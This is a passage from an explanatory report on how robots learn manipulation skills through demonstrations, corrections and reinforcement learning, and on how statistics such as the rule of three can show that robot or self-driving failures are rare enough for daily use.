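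Demonstrating what to do after a mistake can help more. Telrandhe and Sharma's policy for taking the cube back out of the tray succeeded in 3 of 6 attempts in the pilot. After they added 25 demonstrations that began from failures, it succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts in the later sessions. Six attempts are too few for a firm comparison, but the improvement is large.

A person can also provide such examples during the robot's own attempts. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method called DAgger, in which the learner acts, an expert shows what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner adds those answers to its training data. In a common version for robots, an operator watches the attempt and takes the controls when the robot makes a mistake. The recording then shows how to recover from an error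 that this policy makes.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that even an expert who answers questions during practice can't remove the H² in the worst case. The proof uses a specially constructed task, and corrections help on ordinary ones. But Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) write in *π∗0.6*, the technical paper behind Physical Intelligence's post, that taking over disrupts the attempt, that even expert operators correct unevenly, and that corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed.

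### RECAP and the value of a bad attempt

Amin and colleagues trained π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model (VLA), with a method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, corrections and reinforcement learning. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of the task it will practise. Next, robots attempt the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator also steps in to correct the robot.

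Each step of an attempt earns a reward:

- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 for the last step of a success
- −C for the last step of a failure, where C is a large number

The robot takes 50 steps per second, so an espresso that takes 150 seconds scores about −7,500 points. A robot that drops the coffee holder after ten seconds has lost only about 500 points by then. Without a large C, dropping the holder would score better than making the coffee.

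A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction. When an attempt is going well, this is minus the number of steps left. The training program then works out whether each second of movement went better or worse than expected:

A = −50 + V(after) − V(before)

V is the value function's prediction, and A is the advantage, which is the same idea as the adjusted score in the coding agent's training. Suppose V is −3,000, meaning a minute of work remains. If V is −2,900 one second later, A is +50, because the robot has made two seconds of progress in one. If V hasn't changed, A is −50.

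If the robot picks up the coffee holder at a bad angle and V falls to −4,000, A is −1,050. The robot may not fail until it tries to fit the holder into the machine, but the grasp that caused the failure gets the low score. Physical Intelligence uses this example to explain *credit assignment*, the problem of identifying which action caused a result.

The program labels the better movements "positive" and the others "negative", usually setting the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own practice is positive. It labels every human correction positive. It then retrains the VLA on all the data, including failed attempts, with the label as an extra input. The coding agent's warm-up, by contrast, discarded failed attempts. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the "positive" label to prompt the better kind of movement.

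Like the *QT-Opt* team, Amin and colleagues reused old attempts because collecting new ones after every few updates was impractical. They also adapted the PPO training method to learn from the same stored attempts at folding T-shirts, and it produced far fewer successes per hour than RECAP. PPO was at a disadvantage because it normally needs new attempts, but a robot laboratory has to rely on old ones.

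The team tested RECAP on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes. Throughput here means successes per hour, and the gains are over earlier versions of the policy, before it had practised the task:

| Task (time allowed) | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections | Final success rate | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts (200 s) | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Over 90% | Up 50% |
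| Varied laundry (500 s) | 450 | 287 | Below 90% | More than doubled |
| Double espresso (200 s) | 414 | 429 | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Box assembly (600 s) | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | About 90% for folding and labelling | Doubled |

Practice also cut failures by about half on the varied laundry and the espresso. If every espresso attempt had taken the full 200 seconds, the 843 attempts would have occupied a robot for about 47 hours. At ten minutes each, the 1,920 box attempts would have taken 320 robot-hours, split among three robots. Those are a lot of attempts for one skill, but far fewer than the 580,000 grasps used to train *QT-Opt*.

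An attempt at making espresso counted as a success only if the robot finished without a critical mistake, such as dropping the coffee holder or spilling the coffee. The reward penalizes a spill and running out of time equally, so the robot doesn't learn from it that spilling is worse.

Amin and colleagues also report that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The company's post describes an 18-hour run, from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Either would be impressive for a robot that pours liquids, but the length of a run doesn't measure how many drinks went wrong, which would be one in ten at a 90% success rate.

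In another test, the team tried to eliminate one frequent mistake, folding an orange T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The main text presents this as learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned by itself.

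### Practising only the hardest seconds

Many tasks are easy apart from a few seconds. A VLA can usually pick up a network cable, for example, but may fumble when pushing the plug into the socket. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg et al., 2026), also from Physical Intelligence, presents a method for practising only the difficult part. The four tasks in the paper took 30 to 120 seconds each, and the difficult part typically lasted 5 to 20 seconds.

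The team first trains the VLA on one to ten hours of demonstrations of the task. It then adds a network that compresses the VLA's internal description of the scene into a short list of numbers, called the *RL token*. After that, the VLA stays fixed. A much smaller network receives the token and the VLA's proposed movements, and learns to edit the movements. This network is small enough to be updated hundreds of times per second during practice, which would be impractical for a model with billions of adjustable numbers.

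The small network looks for the movement a that maximizes

Q(x, a) − β ‖a − a_VLA‖²

Q is a learned estimate of how likely the movement is to lead to a quick success in situation x, and a_VLA is the VLA's proposal. The second term penalizes movements that differ from the proposal, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps exploration close to movements that already make sense, though unlike a safety filter, it doesn't forbid any movement.

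When Xu and colleagues set β to zero, performance fell more than with any other change they tested. In another test, they hid the VLA's proposal from the small network but kept the penalty. The robot eventually learned the cable task just as well, but failed more often while learning. A good starting point can therefore prevent some failures during training even when it doesn't change the final result.

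Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that training on the network cable task took two hours, of which 15 minutes was robot data and 105 minutes was resets and other overhead. Across the four tasks, training used between 400 and 1,000 attempts. If the cable task needed 400, each attempt took about 2 seconds of recorded movement and 16 seconds of overhead. A robot that moved instantly would have shortened the session by only an eighth.

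The robot became much faster, with a median insertion time of 66 steps, or 1.3 seconds, compared with 228 steps for the VLA alone and 146 for people steering the robot by remote control. Half of its attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The VLA tended to approach the socket, back off and try again, whereas the trained policy pushed the plug in and wiggled it if it caught. Nobody had demonstrated the wiggle, so the robot must have found it through trial and error.

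The VLA was already reliable with the cable, so practice mainly added speed. When the robot had to drive a tiny screw with an electric screwdriver, practice raised the success rate from 20% to 65%, but the robot still failed about one time in three.

In September, *BEE* (2026) reported better results from a method that makes fuller use of corrections. For example, operators may always correct a gripper's height in the same way but vary in how they move it sideways. *BEE* learns this pattern, then keeps the policy close to the human correction where people are consistent and lets it explore where they vary. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, its average success rate was 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for the RL-token method with the same amount of practice data. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks. The *BEE* team chose the tasks and ran the comparison itself,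 so the gap might be smaller elsewhere.

### Robots that undo their own work

Since resets can take longer than the attempts, some researchers have taught robots to do the resetting. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together, one that attempts the task and another that tries to return everything to its starting state.

Leaving a robot to practise without resets doesn't work well. In one simulation, a robot had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Once it caught the ball, it could earn the full reward by holding the cup still, so it never practised catching again. With a second policy to tip the ball out, it learned the task.

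The reset policy also acts as a check on the first one. It estimates Q_reset, the chance of undoing the situation after each proposed action, and the action goes ahead only if

Q_reset > Q_min

Otherwise the reset policy takes over at once. The threshold Q_min is much like Moldovan and Abbeel's δ, the required chance of getting home, but the robot learns the chance from experience instead of calculating it from a map. In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

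If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the system signals for a person to reset the robot. On a simulated task where the robot could knock a puck out of reach, this approach matched the final reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets, though it learned a little more slowly. A simulated runner near a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a higher reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

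Eysenbach and colleagues tested only simulated robots. A real robot would start with poor estimates of which situations it can't undo, and it might have to break a few glasses to improve those estimates.

In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021) applied a broader version of the idea to a real four-fingered hand on a robot arm. The main task was to turn a three-pronged object in the palm. An untrained hand constantly drops the object, and a person would normally have to put it back each time.

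The robot learned four tasks at once: pushing the object to the middle of the table, picking it up, flipping it into the palm and turning it. When the hand dropped the object, the robot went back to practising the earlier tasks, which eventually returned the object to the palm. Early on, the robot spent most of its time pushing the object to the middle. As it improved at each task, it reached the next one more often.

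The hand trained for about 60 hours without a person resetting it and succeeded in turning the object about 70% of the time. In a second experiment, it learned in about 25 hours to insert a pipe into a fitting on the wall, succeeding more than 60% of the time. This is strong evidence that a robot can keep recovering from its own failures for days if the failures are harmless and the hand is durable. Gupta and colleagues had built their hand to run for more than 100 hours without breaking.

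People still did a good deal of work in advance. They chose the tasks, wrote the rules for switching between them, and programmed the arm's movements for the pickup. For the turning task, they also set up cameras to track the object. The method reduces the need for human attention but increases robot time and wear, which Telrandhe and Sharma's cost vector would include. It works only for tasks that a robot can undo, such as putting a pipe into a fitting, and not for tasks like making an espresso.

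### Learning from one demonstration

In July 2026, Liu replaced the human operator with software that corrects the robot automatically, based on a single demonstration. If the arm strays, the software guides it back to the demonstrated path. To free a stuck robot, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

Liu tested the method on six tasks against two others, each of which started with 20 demonstrations. One had no corrections, and the other had a person correcting the robot throughout:

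| Task | Training time | One demonstration, automatic corrections | 20 demonstrations, no corrections | Time to 50 out of 50 with a person correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB connector | 8 min | 50 out of 50 | 20 out of 50 | 6 min |
| Inserting a plug | 8 min | 50 out of 50 | 0 out of 50 | 8 min |
| Hanging up a coat hanger | 33 min | 50 out of 50 | 0 out of 50 | 48 min |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 min | 50 out of 50 | 6 out of 50 | 60 min |
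| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 50 out of 50 | 0 out of 50 | 70 min |
| Pulling open a drawer | 45 min | 50 out of 50 | 0 out of 50 | 45 min |

The automatic corrections were at least as fast as a person on five of the six tasks. The robot also improved on a deliberately inefficient demonstration from Liu, cutting the plug task from 99 steps to 54.

Both kinds of correction were necessary. When the robot couldn't back up after getting stuck, it learned more slowly than with no corrections at all, because the software kept steering it towards places where it jammed. On the drawer task, leaving the corrections on throughout training eventually made the policy worse, because the policy came to depend on them.

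The perfect scores come from 50 nearly identical trials, with the objects starting in the same positions every time. In another experiment, Liu varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres, and the method still beat training without corrections. In every task, the robot held one object and brought it to one target, so most resets probably involved little more than moving the arm back. A person still had to mark each attempt as a success or a failure and choose the safe points on the demonstrated path. Liu also warns that one demonstration can't show how to recover in tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

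### What people still have to supply

These methods reduce the number of real attempts far more than they reduce human work. With the RL-token method, people spend one to ten hours demonstrating each task so that the robot can learn it with 15 minutes to five hours of its own data. During practice, a person also decides when the small network takes over, judges the result and sometimes corrects the robot. Amin and colleagues write that RECAP also relies on people for labels, corrections and resets.

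Corrections seem to be the easiest part to remove. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* practised without any, using their failures to choose which successes to train on. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before it ended. It then searches the fleet's successful attempts for the most similar moments, typically keeps the best ten, and trains on those more often. It never trains the robot to copy the failed movements.

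The resulting policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on five tasks. Each task had 120 trials, run on robots that had not collected any of the training data. The fleet still relied on people for labels, resets and a good starting policy.

All of these methods except the reset-free ones of Eysenbach and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues rely on demonstrations to get started, and most need a policy that already succeeds fairly often. Amin and colleagues describe RECAP's exploration as largely greedy, meaning it relies on small random variations and on people to find new solutions. If a robot always approaches a box from the wrong side, small variations may never lead it to the right one. Training in simulation could supply a starting policy without demonstrations, but only for tasks that a simulator handles well.

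Most of the practice also has to start again for each new task. RECAP produced a specialist for each skill, and the RL-token method trains a new small network for each task. *Learning while Deploying* is the main counterexample, because its 16 robots improved one shared policy on eight tasks, from restocking groceries to brewing tea and mixing cocktails. This typically took only a few hours of real practice, and the longest tasks gained the most. The 95% average covers the same eight tasks the robots practised, so an engineer can't use it to estimate how much practice a ninth would need.

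## Showing that failures are rare enough for daily use

Before anyone can rely on a trained robot, someone has to measure how often it fails. The more reliable the robot, the longer this takes, because rare failures show up only over many attempts.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot makes n attempts without a single failure. If it really fails with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. An engineer who wants 95% confidence can rule out every failure rate that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate left satisfies

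(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a robot succeeds in every test attempt, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For example, Liu's arm inserted a USB connector in all 50 of its test attempts, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

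To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, an engineer needs 30,000 attempts without a failure. At 30 seconds each, the attempts take 250 hours, or more than ten days of running day and night. If each attempt also needs a minute of resetting and pausing, as in Ankile and colleagues' cable session, the total rises to 750 hours. At the slowest speed that Graviet and colleagues measured, 10,000 software sandboxes could run 30,000 coding attempts in about two minutes, not counting the model's computation.

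If the robot fails during the test, reaching the same conclusion takes more attempts:

| Failures during the test | Attempts needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 | 47,400 | 395 hours |
| 2 | 63,000 | 525 hours |
| 3 | 77,500 | 646 hours |

The engineer should choose the length of the test in advance. Extending it after every failure until the numbers look good would give an unreliable robot extra chances to pass.

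A good robot can also fail the test by bad luck. One that fails on average once in 30,000 attempts is three times better than the target, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 attempts without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 285,000 attempts.

The result applies only to the policy the engineer tested. If further training significantly changes the robot's behaviour, the count has to start again, because the new policy may have new weaknesses. A team with one robot and a new policy every week would never finish, since a week has only 168 hours. Ten robots could finish in 25 hours, with the same total wear and number of resets.

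The test attempts also have to resemble the robot's future work. Thirty thousand pours into the same glass under the same lamp show little about how reliably the robot will pour at a crowded kitchen table. Simulation can help engineers find weaknesses, but a simulator that overestimates success rates, as Hickok's did, can't confirm a failure rate of 0.01%.

The rule also applies to time. Showing that a robot fails less than once a year takes three robot-years without a failure, however fast the robot works. In the example from Rachman and colleagues, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability makes 100 mistakes a day. To make less than one mistake a day, it would need to be more than 99.99% reliable, and three days without a mistake would be enough to show this. To make less than one a year, it would need to be about 99.99997% reliable. A hundred identical robots could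 show this in 11 days, but only if none of them made a mistake.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5 on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot was an Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. It did *kitting*, which meant picking metal brackets out of a bin of loose parts and placing them in containers in the order the line needed them. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

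According to 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model improved greatly after a few weeks of extra training and its performance dropped only slightly on the real production lines. A small drop would be encouraging, because moving to a new setting often causes a large one.

The 96% success rate is hard to judge without more detail. Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials the robot made or how fast the line was moving, according to 凤凰网. Neither that report nor Gasgoo's gives the number of interventions, so it is unclear whether any of the successes needed a person's help.

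Running more trials gives a more precise estimate of a robot's success rate. If a robot succeeds in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. If it succeeds in 960 of 1,000, the range is about 95% to 97%.

The number of failures also depends on how fast the robot works. A robot that handles one bracket every 30 seconds and fails 4% of the time would fail about 38 times in an eight-hour shift. At one bracket a minute, it would fail about 19 times. If a person needed two minutes to correct each failure, corrections at the faster pace would take more than an hour of that person's day.

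These calculations assume that the 96% refers to single brackets. If a car needed ten brackets and the robot placed each one correctly 96% of the time, only about 66% of cars would have all ten right. If the 96% refers to whole sets of ten, the robot would be placing about 99.6% of brackets correctly.

In the laboratory, Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so an increase of 100% means that the success rate doubled. 凤凰网 also gives results for individual tasks:

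| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a cup off a hook and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Success at several of these tasks went from impossible to fairly likely in one generation of models. But even the perfect score with the tongs doesn't show that failures are rare. If the earlier model's 5% was one success in 20 attempts, and the new model also made 20 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 15% by the rule of three.

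### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have faced this problem for longer than makers of household robots. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. They compared the cars with human drivers in the United States, whose driving in 2013 led to 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

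By the rule of three, showing that self-driving cars match the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles takes about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 1.09 × 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quoted this estimate on a safety mailing list after such a crash. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

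Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. The same calculation requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury, roughly a seventieth of the distance needed for deaths. In safety testing generally, the worst accidents are usually the rarest, so they take the most attempts to measure.

Ten years later, the robotaxi operator Waymo has driven about as far as the RAND estimate. The distances it lists for five areas add up to about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in those areas, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off (357 fewer).

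Those figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap too large to plausibly be luck. They also imply about 78 crashes that set off an airbag, instead of 435. The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault, so Waymo can't improve its numbers by blaming the other driver.

The evidence about deaths alone is weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is lower. The figure for serious crashes combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't show whether deaths alone are lower. It is still good evidence that the cars are safer overall, since deaths and serious injuries often come from similar crashes.

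Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind Waymo's comparison has passed peer review, but that analysts note the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The record therefore can't show how the cars would handle an unmapped mountain road. The software also changed over the years in which the cars drove these miles, so the record includes results from earlier versions as well as the current one.

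If Waymo had to restart its mile count after a major change, it could accumulate the miles faster than RAND's hypothetical fleet. The company reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so it added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, another 275 million would take about 16 months.

A home robot would be harder to assess. Police and hospitals record serious car crashes, which gives self-driving cars a human crash rate to beat. Nobody records how often people spill coffee or drop a plate, and the injury records for robots mostly concern factory machines that follow programmed motions.

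### Making failures affordable

Robots can enter daily use without proof of near-perfect reliability if their failures do little harm. Owners can put a fence around the robot, limit its speed and strength, keep a helper on call, or give it work in which mistakes have minor consequences. These measures lower f, the extra cost of a failure, even if p, the success rate, stays the same.

Warehouse picking uses several of them. The research group Epoch AI, which reviewed what robots could do in 2026, describes an Amazon robot arm called Vulcan that moves items between storage pods and compartments. It can handle books, bottles and fragile things like a bag of sweets at close to human speed. Vulcan works in an area closed to people and calls for human help when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Epoch AI that robots in warehouses like these are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

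The difference between those two figures greatly changes how many helpers are needed. Suppose a robot picks an item every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, and each failure takes a person one minute to fix. At 99% reliability, the robot needs 3.6 minutes of help per hour, so one person could look after about 16 robots. At 99.9%, one person could look after more than 160. In practice, one person could look after fewer because robots would sometimes need help at the same time.

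A helper can correct only the failures that someone or something detects. A robot that drops a box can stop and ask for help, but one that puts a right-looking item in the wrong compartment may carry on, and nobody may notice the mistake until a customer opens the parcel. A low number of calls for help therefore doesn't prove that the robot is reliable.

Developers normally give a robot more freedom in stages. Epoch AI grades tasks on a five-step scale that runs from early research through laboratory tests and small pilots to full commercial use. It puts warehouse picking at the top and sorting packages on a conveyor belt two steps lower, although a humanoid from Figure sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95% in an unedited one-hour demonstration. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker. Epoch AI judged it reliable enough to deploy, at least on a limited scale,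 but knew of no actual deployments.

Some jobs need very little protection against failure because the robot can try again. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, and a box usually survives a clumsy grip. Stretch appears to be faster than a person, though an employee has to bring it to the right place.

### Safety standards

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the whole installation, including its fences and sensors. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people.

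One approach in that guidance is to keep the robot away from people while it moves. A sensor detects anyone approaching, and the robot slows down or stops in time. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs half a second to detect someone and stop, the person can cover 0.8 metres, so the sensor has to react before they come that close. The engineer then adds the distance the robot travels while stopping and a margin for sensor error.

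The alternative is to allow contact but limit its force. For a hand trapped against the robot, the guidance allows about 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. A robot that stays within that limit may be too weak or too slow for some jobs. The limit also doesn't adequately protect people from sharp tools, because a knife can cut someone with very little force.

With these protections, engineers only need to prove that the stopping system works, which is much simpler than proving that the learned policy never makes a mistake. One common grade of safety system, called performance level d, must have less than a one-in-a-million chance per hour of failing dangerously. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take 3 million hours, or more than 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the chance of failure from the known failure rates of the parts, and they add backup circuits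 and automatic checks. Nobody can yet do the same calculation for a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

Humanoids don't fit this approach well. When the power is cut, brakes usually hold a fixed arm in place, but a humanoid falls over, perhaps onto the person the stop was supposed to protect. In 2025, ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. A humanoid maker can still use the general rules for machinery and keep people out of the robot's reach, as factories do with ordinary arms. But this gives up one of the main reasons for building a humanoid, which is to work in places designed for people.

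Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 is software meant to make contact less likely by adjusting a robot's movements during a task to avoid nearby hazards. According to 凤凰网, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. Without the original rates, these figures don't show how many unsafe attempts remain. If the rate near people rose from 60% to 86%, for example, about one attempt in seven would still be unsafe or incomplete. Such a system could reduce the number of emergency stops, but a home would still need other protection.

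### Data from robots at work

A robot with a job can pay for its own practice. Suppose it earns r for each success. Using c for the ordinary cost of an attempt and f for the extra cost of a failure, the average profit per attempt is

p r − c − (1 − p) f

If this is positive, more attempts bring in more money, and the budget B from the earlier formula no longer limits the number of attempts. The robot could then collect data for years without research funding.

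Suppose a hypothetical parcel sorter earns 5 cents for each parcel it sorts correctly and costs 3 cents per attempt to run. If a mistake costs $1, the sorter makes a profit once it succeeds more than about 98.1% of the time. If a mistake costs $100, it needs a success rate of more than 99.98%. When mistakes cost $1, the owner can put the robot to work and let it improve there, but when they cost $100, the owner has to pay in advance for most of the improvement and for the testing that shows the robot is good enough.

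Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels, has benefited from failures that do little harm. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company's chief scientist, reports in *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025) that its robots have collected 200,000 hours of data while sorting 100 million packages. That is about 7 seconds per package, and 250 times the robot-hours collected for *QT-Opt*. Goldberg considers collecting data from robots at work the most practical way to get more.

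A sorting machine that drops a parcel or sends it to the wrong place usually causes a delay and perhaps a dented box. If Ambi's robots failed once in 1,000 packages, the 100 million packages would have included 100,000 failures, far more than a laboratory could stage. Working robots also make enough attempts to measure rare failures, as long as the company detects and records the failures. After 100 million packages without a particular kind of accident, the rule of three would put its rate below about 1 in 33 million.

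Newer tools may let engineers learn more from each failure. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon can analyse a video of a failed attempt, suggest what went wrong, and test possible fixes in simulation and on real robots. It can also turn pictures of a real scene into thousands of simulated practice attempts. A company with many robots at work would have more failures to study and more scenes to simulate.

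But the data mostly covers tasks that robots can already do cheaply and safely. Goldberg argues only that Ambi's data closes the gap with language models for one practical class of robot skills, not for robots in general. A robot may learn a lot about gripping boxes and bags from a hundred million parcels, but almost nothing about pouring soup. Epoch AI found that developers rarely show robots transferring their skills to new objects, places and tasks, and considers such transfer the main bottleneck for most uses.

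In homes, this kind of practice could begin with laundry. Epoch AI estimates that a robot that could fold clothes and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large market even at about $20,000. A badly folded shirt can be folded again, so the owner may tolerate one failure in ten while the robot collects data. In cooking, bad timing can ruin a meal and the worst mistakes can start a fire, so a careful buyer would want evidence from many other kitchens before letting the robot use the stove.

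## Other explanations for the gap

Many roboticists think robots lag behind digital AI mainly because of a shortage of data, rather than the cost of failure. Robots at work collect data mostly about tasks they already do well, which leaves little about anything else. Others blame clumsy hands and weak touch sensing, the difficulty of checking results, or the price and complexity of the machines. These explanations overlap, but for some skills, one fits much better than another.

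### The 100,000-year data gap

*Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings.

The estimate converts words into reading time. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A person reading nonstop at 240 words a minute would finish 126 million words a year, so the text alone would take nearly 90,000 years.

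A robot needs video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the web has almost none of that. Goldberg considers simulators and YouTube videos unreliable substitutes for teaching robots to handle objects. Simulators get contact slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computer vision can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.

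At the 2025 rate of collection, matching the language data would take 100,000 years. That figure is a fair measure of the shortage but a poor forecast, because the rate can rise. If companies recorded one year of data in the first year and doubled the annual amount every year after that, their total would pass 100,000 years in the 17th year. Alternatively, 100,000 robots running day and night could record that much in a year, and paying people $20 an hour to steer them would cost about $17.5 billion. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* in May 2025 that large technology companies were already spending tens of billions of dollars on humanoids.

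Comparing reading time with robot time is also doubtful. In the minute a person takes to read about 240 words, a robot can record several camera views and 3,000 motor commands, but most of those commands barely differ from the ones before. A minute of robot data could therefore be worth more or less than a minute of reading. Robots can also use what a model has learned from the web about cups and kettles, so they may not need to collect an equal amount of their own data. A five-year-old child has been awake for only about 20,000 hours and handles everyday objects better than any robot, though evolution gave the child a head start.

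The variety of a robot's training data probably matters more than the number of hours. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that variations in physical conditions multiply. A robot that must handle ten objects, ten surfaces, ten kinds of lighting and ten positions faces 10,000 combinations, and a thousand years of sorting parcels would cover few of them.

According to Nie and colleagues, robot data is missing because it doesn't exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator, whereas people had already written books and web pages for other reasons. The data gap therefore exists partly because attempts are expensive. But a demonstration takes up an operator's time even when it succeeds, so most of this expense is part of c, the ordinary cost of an attempt, not f, the extra cost of a failure.

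### Hands and touch

More data of the usual kind might not help if it leaves out touch. Brooks's *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* supports this with an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden. A person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed the person's fingertips, the task took four times as long, with many failed attempts to pick up a match. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip.

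According to Brooks, machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people already had ways to record, store and replay them, and knew which parts of the signal to keep. Nobody has built anything comparable for touch. A video of a hand turning a key doesn't record how hard the fingers press, so a robot trained on a million such videos may still lack the information it needs. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

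Robot hands are also a problem. Newman notes that some have as many as 27 independent movements, slightly more than a human hand, but none matches its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip, but the sensors don't survive heavy use. This makes practice more expensive, because a robot that learns by touch wears out its sensors. Most robots still use two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s.

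To tell bad hands from bad control, a person can try the task by steering the robot remotely. If they succeed, the robot's hands are good enough for that task. In the RL-token experiments, people plugged in a network cable this way, and the trained policy later did it faster than they had. The match experiment also shows that dexterity can survive some loss of touch, since the person eventually lit the match, though they still had feeling in the rest of the hand.

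Results on a set of household challenges also count against the touch explanation. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, published 15 challenges for humanoids in September 2025, some of which he thought would require force sensing. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, including spreading peanut butter, with a robot that had cameras but no force sensors. A camera on the wrist shows the rubber fingers and the object bending, which gives the model clues about force.

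Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and now thinks home robots are at least six years away instead of at least 15. The result shows that touch is less necessary for many household tasks than Brooks's argument suggests, though not that cameras are enough for reliable work. Holson warns that the same robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different.

### Checking, integration and price

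A robot can also be unsure whether it has succeeded. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), language models steered a real robot that stacked thin-walled bowls. The gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. Weaker models often misread the signal and let go of bowls they had already gripped, while stronger ones lifted the gripper to check.

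A lack of automatic checks does not seem to be the main obstacle. A simulator can score every attempt automatically, but the OmniReset policy for inserting a drawer did well in simulation and usually failed on a real robot. Automatic checks are also becoming easier in the physical world. Leet and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to grade videos of the attempts, though it was also one of the models they were testing.

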